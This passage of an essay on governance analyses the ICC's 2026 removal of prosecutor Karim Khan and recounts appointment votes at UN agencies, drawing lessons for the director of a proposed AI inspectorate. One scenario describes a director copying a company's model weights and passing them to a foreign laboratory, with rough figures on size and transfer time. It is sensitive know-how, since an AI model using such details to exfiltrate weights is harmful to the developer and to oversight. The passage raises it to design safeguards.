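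The Bureau, the Assembly's 21-state executive committee, gave the report to three senior judges from South Africa, Belgium and Jamaica. On 9 March 2026 they concluded unanimously that the investigators' findings did not establish misconduct. A majority of the Bureau disagreed. After inviting submissions from Khan and the complainant, the Bureau found in June that he had committed serious misconduct and suspended him. On 24 July the Assembly removed him by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions, according to Ynet's *ICC removes prosecutor who sought Netanyahu arrest warrant*.

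The judges' opinion and the states' decision contradict each other less than they seem to. The judges found that the investigators' report did not prove misconduct, which is a weaker conclusion than that none took place. Scottish Legal News' *ICC governing body to assess judges’ advice in Karim Khan misconduct case* reports that the panel applied the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, and did not question any witnesses. FIPA's *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work* quotes the panel's complaint that the investigators "did not resolve narrative inconsistencies". Mwende quotes Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, who argued that the investigators had avoided making findings and so forced the panel "to rule on a void".

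The investigators left it to the judges to decide whom to believe, but the judges thought the investigators should have done so. As a result, diplomats had to decide. James Eadie, a barrister instructed by Khan's lawyers, warned the Bureau about this in November 2025. He wanted judges to hear the witnesses and establish the facts. Khan's team had asked for such a hearing in July 2025 and did not get one.

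Defenders of the Bureau are right that, under the rules, the panel was only an adviser. The Assembly of States Parties' *Statement by the ASP Presidency* (2025) had said before the panel started that its task was to assist the Bureau. But if a committee of governments finds someone guilty after the only judges in the process found the case not proven, the process will look political even if the governments are correct.

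Khan's opportunity to defend himself is also in dispute. His lawyer complained that he could make no submissions and was shut out of the session, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). In the closing meeting of the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*, the Assembly's president listed his earlier submissions to the panel and the Bureau among the material that states had considered. Both statements can be true, because he had answered the charges in writing but not in front of the states that voted on them.

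The members also changed the rules during the process. Mwende, citing Middle East Eye, reports that the Bureau merged two planned votes, on misconduct and on removal, into one. Sierra Leone proposed a change that would have made removal harder, but its motion failed at the start of the session, according to the Associated Press account in WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). The Assembly had also amended its disciplinary rules in 2025, and Opinio Juris' *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court* (2026) discusses whether the amended rules should have applied to Khan.

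The Assembly restored the votes of seven states that were behind on their dues, according to the transcript of the opening meeting in the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026). Because the threshold was fixed at 63, each state without a vote would in effect have counted in Khan's favour.

The United States had put Khan under sanctions and was campaigning to dismantle the court, but it isn't a member and had no vote on his removal. The State Department called him "only one small cog" in a corrupt institution, according to Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*. Some organisations that oppose the American campaign supported the removal, including the human rights federation FIDH, which welcomed it in *International Criminal Court Prosecutor’s removal*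 (2026). Some governments may still have voted against Khan because of the Netanyahu warrant, but the ballot was secret.

If removing a prosecutor took as many votes as removing a judge, 82 would have been two too few.

Khan's lawyer promised a legal challenge, which Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026) describes as unlikely to succeed. No filing was public by early December. The ICC accepts the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction over its staff, so the Bustani judgment would help him get a hearing there. His case on the substance would be weaker than Bustani's, because the Assembly stated a ground, had an investigation and read his defence. His best argument would be that no independent body both heard the witnesses and decided the case. According to the Russian tabloid Life.ru, the search for a successor has begun and the election is planned for December 2027, which would be 17 months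 after the removal.

### Delay, pressure on judges and secret evidence

Judicial procedures are slow. Khan's case took about 20 months from the start of the UN inquiry, and deadlines did not help much. The panel had 30 days but took three months because the Bureau kept granting extensions, according to Middle East Eye's *Judges clear ICC prosecutor Karim Khan*. Suspension with pay makes a delay tolerable for the members because it keeps a suspect director away from the files. But it is open to abuse, as the Latvian case suggests. The director should therefore go back to work if the judges miss their deadline.

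Another objection is that the judges owe their places to the same governments. ABILA (2026), a committee of American international lawyers, noted that the Bureau had not published its criteria for choosing the three judges in Khan's case. States can reduce this problem by electing a list of judges before there is anyone to accuse and drawing a panel by lot. Suppose the list has 15 names and four of them would favour a superpower whatever the evidence. Those four would hold a majority in 231 of the 3,003 possible panels of five, or 7.7 per cent. If the superpower's supporters could choose the panel after the accusation, they could guarantee that majority.

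A superpower can also punish the judges. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, writes that American and Russian sanctions cover the ICC's president, nine of its judges and both deputy prosecutors. American sanctions freeze a person's assets in the United States and stop American companies from dealing with that person, which can disable bank cards and online accounts outside the country. Private lawsuits are another risk. In November 2026 a Jerusalem court ordered Khan personally to pay 25 million shekels, about $7.7 million, to relatives of hostages who accused him of acting too slowly against Hamas, according to JNS's *Jerusalem court orders ICC’s Kahn to pay 25 million shekels*.

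A treaty can grant the judges immunity and suspend the vote of any member that imposes sanctions on them. These rules would bind a superpower that belonged to the inspectorate more than the ICC's rules can bind the United States, which is not an ICC member. I would not rely heavily on them, though, because other states would have to be willing to enforce them against a country that supplies their chips. Laucci complains that the ICC's own members have given its sanctioned officials only "cautious and minimalist" support.

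Secret evidence would be a bigger problem for an AI verification body than for a central bank. If a director is accused of leaking a company's technology, the evidence may include that technology, or an intercepted message that a government will not release. Judges could let a lawyer with a security clearance see the material on the director's behalf. Britain uses such lawyers in some national security cases, but they usually cannot discuss the secret material with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain it. It is safer to let judges consider secret evidence but forbid them to remove a director on that evidence alone. Some guilty directors would then stay in office because a government would not reveal its source.

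### A removal clause for an AI director

In plain words, a clause that takes account of these cases might read as follows, for a body with a council of 15.

1. The director can lose the post early only for leaking protected information, deliberately or through gross carelessness; falsifying or suppressing a finding; taking orders or favours from a government or company; serious personal misconduct; or being unable to work for more than 90 days. A loss of confidence is not a ground, and neither is an honest mistake in a report.
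2. Any five council members, or the body's chief auditor, can bring a case. They must state the charge in writing and attach their evidence. Nobody can bring the same charge twice without new evidence.
3. Five judges decide, drawn by lot from a list of 15 whom the assembly has elected in advance for a single nine-year term. No judge may come from the United States, China, the director's own country or an accusing state. The judges question witnesses themselves and need clear and convincing evidence. Their ruling is final, and the states do not vote on it.
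4. The head of security can cut off the director's access to protected files at once. Only a judge can suspend the director, within 48 hours of a request and with full pay. A deputy then takes over, and inspections already approved go ahead.
5. The judges must rule within 120 days. If they do not, the suspension ends, although the director stays locked out of the files in dispute until they do. The assembly cannot appoint a successor before the ruling.

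The threshold in the second rule is low because bringing a case does not itself remove the director. If bringing a case took ten votes, a superpower with five partners could protect a captured director by keeping the case from reaching a judge. UN tribunals use the "clear and convincing" standard when a staff member faces dismissal for misconduct, and it is lower than the standard the panel applied to Khan. The deadline is short compared with the time Khan's panel took.

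If governments refuse to give up the final vote, the treaty should at least allow a removal vote only after the judges have found misconduct. A blocking minority could then keep a director in office despite that finding, which the clause as drafted prevents.

### A false accusation and a real leak

Suppose the director reports a hidden training run in superpower B, and B responds by accusing the director of passing inspection photographs to superpower A. B finds four partners on the council and files a case. Its evidence is a summary from its intelligence service, with no names, dates or copies of the photographs. The judge on duty refuses to suspend the director, who keeps working. Unless B produces better evidence, it loses the case and cannot bring the same charge again.

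B could still harm the director by inventing a new charge each time, since four cases of 120 days each would fill a third of a four-year term. Judges could throw out a baseless case in the first week, but only if they were willing to call a superpower's evidence baseless. If the head of security were B's citizen, B could also lock the director out of the relevant files with no judge involved, so a judge should have to confirm the lockout within the same 48 hours.

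Suppose the accusation is true, and during an inspection the director copied the weights of an American company's best model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and gave them to a Chinese laboratory. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection.

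The next morning, the access records show the copying. The head of security locks the director out, the auditor brings a case without waiting for any government, and a judge suspends the director within two days. China cannot block any of this, even with allies on the council. The company could prove the leak without showing the judges its model, because they could compare digital fingerprints of the original file and the file found in the laboratory. But the fingerprints would differ if even a single weight had been changed, and China might not let anyone into the laboratory to look.

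The judges remove the director four months later, but the Chinese laboratory still has the weights. To prevent this, the inspection rules would have had to make it impossible for anyone on the staff, including the director, to copy a model's weights.

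## Past votes recounted under other rules

The 82 votes against Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, would not have been enough to remove him under the court's rule for judges. Any vote with a public count can be tested against a different rule in the same way.

In the table, votes against include votes for any other candidate, and the numbers in brackets are the votes needed.

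| Ballot | For, against, abstaining | Result at the time | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, Boutros-Ghali's second term, 1996 | 14–1–0 | US veto | Passes (10) | Passes (10) |
| UN, Grynspan, straw poll of 30 November 2026 | 11–4–0 | Two permanent members opposed | Passes (10) | Passes (10) |
| IAEA, Amano, run-off, July 2009 | 23–12–0 | Failed | Fails (24) | Fails (24) |
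| IAEA, Amano, yes-or-no vote, July 2009 | 23–11–1 | Won | Passes (23) | Fails (24) |
| IAEA, Grossi, 2019 | 24–10–1 | Won | Passes (23) | Passes (24) |
| UN climate panel, Pachauri, 2002 | 76–56–0 | Won | Fails (88) | Fails (at least 88) |
| FAO, Qu, 2019 | 108–83–0 | Won | Fails (128) | Fails (at least 128) |
| WIPO committee, Tang, 2020 | 55–28–0 | Won | Fails (56) | Fails (56) |
| CTBTO, Floyd, December 2020 | 91–46–3 | Failed | Fails (92) | Fails (94) |
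| CTBTO, Floyd, May 2021 | 96–48–2 | Won | Passes (96) | Fails (at least 98) |
| ITU, Bogdan-Martin, 2022 | 139–25–8 | Won | Passes (110) | Passes (about 130) |
| OPCW, removal of Bustani, 2002 | 48–7–43 | Removed | Passes (37) | Fails (97) |
| ICC, removal of Khan, 2026 | 82–13–15 | Removed | Passes (64) | Fails (84) |

For the CTBTO, the last column counts only members with voting rights. For the ITU, the abstention column counts the eight ballots cast for neither candidate.

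Rebeca Grynspan's 11 votes for UN Secretary-General fail only because of the veto. *Article III* of MIRI's draft treaty gives nobody on its 15-member council a veto, so a two-thirds majority of ten votes would be enough. Grynspan received at least ten votes in six of the ten straw polls, first on 30 July. A two-thirds rule could have settled the contest that day, five months before the post fell vacant.

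The outcome under a two-thirds rule depends on whether the rule counts all 15 members or only those voting for or against. Many governments had no opinion in July. If their ballots count as abstentions, four candidates qualify for the one post: Grynspan (10–1), Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (9–2), Rafael Grossi (7–2) and María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador (5–2). If the rule counts all 15 members, only Grynspan qualifies.

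Bustani lost by 48 to 7, the most lopsided result in the table, but a rule requiring two-thirds of all members would have kept him in office. Disarmament Diplomacy counted 145 member states, so dismissal would have needed 97 votes. Even if all 43 abstaining states had voted to dismiss him, the motion would have fallen short with 91. Only 98 states took part in the roll call, so 97 of them would have had to agree. At the ICC, 110 of 125 members took part, and the vote on Khan came within two votes of the same two-thirds threshold. In a large assembly, counting all members can therefore protect a director, honest or captured, simply because too few members attend.

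### How often the post would have stayed empty

The table covers nine contests for a post, counting only the last ballot in each. All nine winners had a simple majority of the votes cast. Three of them, at the climate panel, FAO and WIPO, would have fallen short if the rule had required two-thirds of the votes cast. If it had required two-thirds of all members, Amano and Floyd would also have fallen short, making five.

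Under a consensus rule, all nine votes would fail, since somebody opposed the leading candidate every time. This overstates how often consensus would fail, because governments that vote no in a secret ballot don't always object openly. Eleven governments voted against Amano in July 2009, and World Nuclear News reported that the Board's chair would propose appointing him by acclamation the next day. But those governments already knew they had lost. If one objection could have stopped him, some would probably have made it.

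A failed ballot also does not by itself leave the post empty. Tang's 55 votes at WIPO were one short of two-thirds. Amano was also one vote short in the run-offs of July 2009, as was Floyd in December 2020. Amano won on another ballot the same afternoon, and Floyd won five months later. Tang would probably have won the extra vote too, though perhaps not quickly.

Qu's case at FAO is harder. He was 20 votes short, so even with all 12 of the Georgian candidate's votes, he would have needed eight more from supporters of his French rival, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle. She was further away, since her 71 votes and the Georgian's 12 make 83. Either camp could have blocked the other indefinitely. Pachauri had the same problem on a smaller scale, because he would still have been five votes short with the third candidate's seven.

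A two-thirds rule would have produced one near miss and two serious deadlocks in nine contests. The sample is small, and it is biased because the table excludes bodies that choose a head without a ballot, such as the IMF, since there are no votes to count. Most of their choices would presumably pass a two-thirds vote, in which case the failure rate across all appointments would be well below a third.

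### How often one superpower would have decided

A rule can leave a post empty without giving a superpower any special power, so the two effects need separate counts. The United States or China is on record as opposing a candidate in five appointments. The United States opposed Boutros-Ghali in 1996, ElBaradei's third term at the IAEA in 2005, Qu in 2019 and Okonjo-Iweala at the WTO in 2020. China backed Wang Binying against Tang in 2020.

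Under consensus, or with a veto, the superpower could have blocked the candidate alone in all five. With two-thirds of the votes cast, its own vote would have mattered in one:

- Boutros-Ghali had 14 votes of 15, and only the United States objected to Okonjo-Iweala. Both would have won.
- Washington looked for 12 governments to stop ElBaradei and did not find them.
- Qu would have failed, but 64 votes were enough to block him and his rivals had 83. He would have failed even if the United States had stayed at home.
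- Tang would have failed by one vote, so China could have decided the matter. If it had abstained, 55 votes out of 82 would have been enough.

China would have shared that power with each of the other 27 governments that voted for Wang. Under a simple majority, neither superpower's vote would have decided any of the five.

This count covers only a superpower's own vote. American lobbying may have influenced some of the 83 votes against Qu, but the count can't adjust for that. The UN poll of November 2026 is not among the five because the two permanent members that opposed Grynspan are unknown and may not include either superpower.

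An AI inspectorate has most reason to fear a contest in which two great powers each block the other's choice. None of the five is like that, but the UN had such a contest in 1981. Through 16 formal ballots in three weeks, China vetoed a third term for Kurt Waldheim and the United States vetoed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, according to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026). The Council's president, Olara Otunnu, persuaded both men to step aside. He then gave the permanent members a list of nine new names and asked which they would discourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar was broadly acceptable, and the Council recommended him on 11 December.

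Without vetoes, one of the two original candidates might well have won within days. The vetoes delayed the Council's choice by about six weeks but led to a candidate whom both China and the United States could accept. This outcome is the strongest argument for a veto in these records, but it depended on both original candidates being willing to withdraw.

### Weighted votes and the secret ballot

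A weighted recount requires a record of how each government voted, because 11 governments can hold most of the weighted votes or fewer than half, depending on which 11 they are. A secret ballot shows only how many governments voted each way, so a recount can establish the highest and lowest possible weighted totals but not the actual total.

Suppose the Security Council had 100 votes, with 24 each for the United States and China and four for each of the other 13 members. On 30 November, JNS reported, three permanent members supported Grynspan and two opposed her. Two opponents out of five can be any of ten pairs:

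- In three pairs neither superpower opposed her. She has 84 votes.
- In six pairs one of them did. She has 64.
- In one pair both did. She has 44.

The bounds are thus 44 and 84. If she needs 51 votes, she loses only if Washington and Beijing both opposed her. A double majority of eight states and 51 votes gives the same answer, since she already has 11 states. If she needs 67 votes, she wins only if both supported her. (The ten pairs aren't equally likely, so these aren't odds.)

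With 24 votes, neither superpower has a formal veto at a two-thirds threshold, because the other members hold 76. But three other members also opposed Grynspan, which would have left her with 64. A candidate supported by 11 of the 15 governments could have lost because one superpower was among the other four.

When a ballot is open, the recount gives an exact result instead of bounds. The OPCW recorded every government's vote on removing Bustani as Director-General, including an American yes and a Chinese no. If each superpower again has 24 per cent of the votes and the other 143 members share the remaining 52 per cent equally, the yes side has 41.1 per cent and the no side 26.2. The yes side therefore has 61 per cent of the votes cast, enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. If China had abstained, it would have had 95 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, China's no vote would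 thus have kept Bustani in office, although 48 governments voted to remove him.

Those weights suit the AI industry of 2026 better than the chemical industry of 2002. Weighting by budget share is more realistic for the OPCW, whose *Scale of Assessments for 2002* (2001) listed what each member owed. The United States paid 22 per cent (Brugger 2002). Even if no other supporter had paid anything, the seven opponents would have needed more than 11 per cent between them to prevent a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Japan, Germany, Britain and Italy, all large contributors, also voted yes, so the seven would have needed far more than that, and Bustani would almost certainly have lost.

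A double majority, requiring most member states as well as most of the budget contributions, would have kept José Bustani in office in 2002, because the motion to remove him got 48 votes and would have needed 73 of 145. Weighting votes by contributions alone would still have removed him. *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) shows that the OPCW still follows the UN's scale, on which the share of China, which voted against removal, is far larger than it was in 2002. With today's shares, the weighted vote would have been much closer.

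### Votes cast with another rule in mind

These recounts assume that governments would have voted the same way under any rule, but the vote counts give reason to doubt that. Under two-thirds rules, Amano and Floyd won with exactly the votes they needed, and Grossi with one more. Tang and Qu, who needed only a simple majority, had 13 and 12 votes more than they needed. Part of the difference arises because a body that requires two-thirds keeps voting until a candidate gets that many. But campaigns also aim for the threshold. Tang's backers needed 42 votes and had no particular reason to seek more than the 55 they got.

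At the UN the veto has had a similar effect. In the last votes or straw polls before the appointments of 1991, 1996, 2006 and 2016, no member opposed the winner, according to Security Council Report. All four winners would have passed under any of the rules that count states equally, including consensus. But the Council had kept polling until no member with a veto objected, so these results don't show that the rule hardly matters. France is generally understood to have dropped its opposition to Kofi Annan in 1996 after a promise of a senior UN post. Under a two-thirds rule, France could not have blocked Annan alone and would have had much less bargaining power.

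Straw polls are weaker evidence than formal votes. In October 1991 Bernard Chidzero of Zimbabwe received ten votes in a straw poll, two-thirds of the Council, but only seven in the formal vote a month later. In a straw poll, a member can encourage several candidates at once or discourage one it would eventually accept. After the poll of 20 November 2026, Minh-Thu Pham, the former adviser to Annan, suggested to Massoud that the permanent members sensed the end was near and were trying to extract commitments. If so, some of the four votes against Grynspan were bargaining tactics, and she was closer to winning than 11–4 suggests. The figures also cannot be checked, because the Council keeps no official record and destroys the ballots, according to The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026).

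Other rules would also have changed who stood. Some people never stood for Secretary-General because they expected a veto, and without vetoes the 11 governments that encouraged Grynspan might have preferred one of them. Under a two-thirds rule at FAO, China might have nominated somebody with more support in Europe, or the Europeans might have looked for a candidate whom more developing countries liked.

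The recount's main limitation is that none of these bodies inspected AI developers. The three contests that a two-thirds rule would have upset were for the heads of a climate panel, a food agency and a patent office, and the United States and China could accept losing any of them. I am most wary of the recount's reassuring results. The United States found too few allies to stop ElBaradei in 2005, when his inspectors were examining Iran. It might have tried much harder to stop him if they had been inspecting American data centres.
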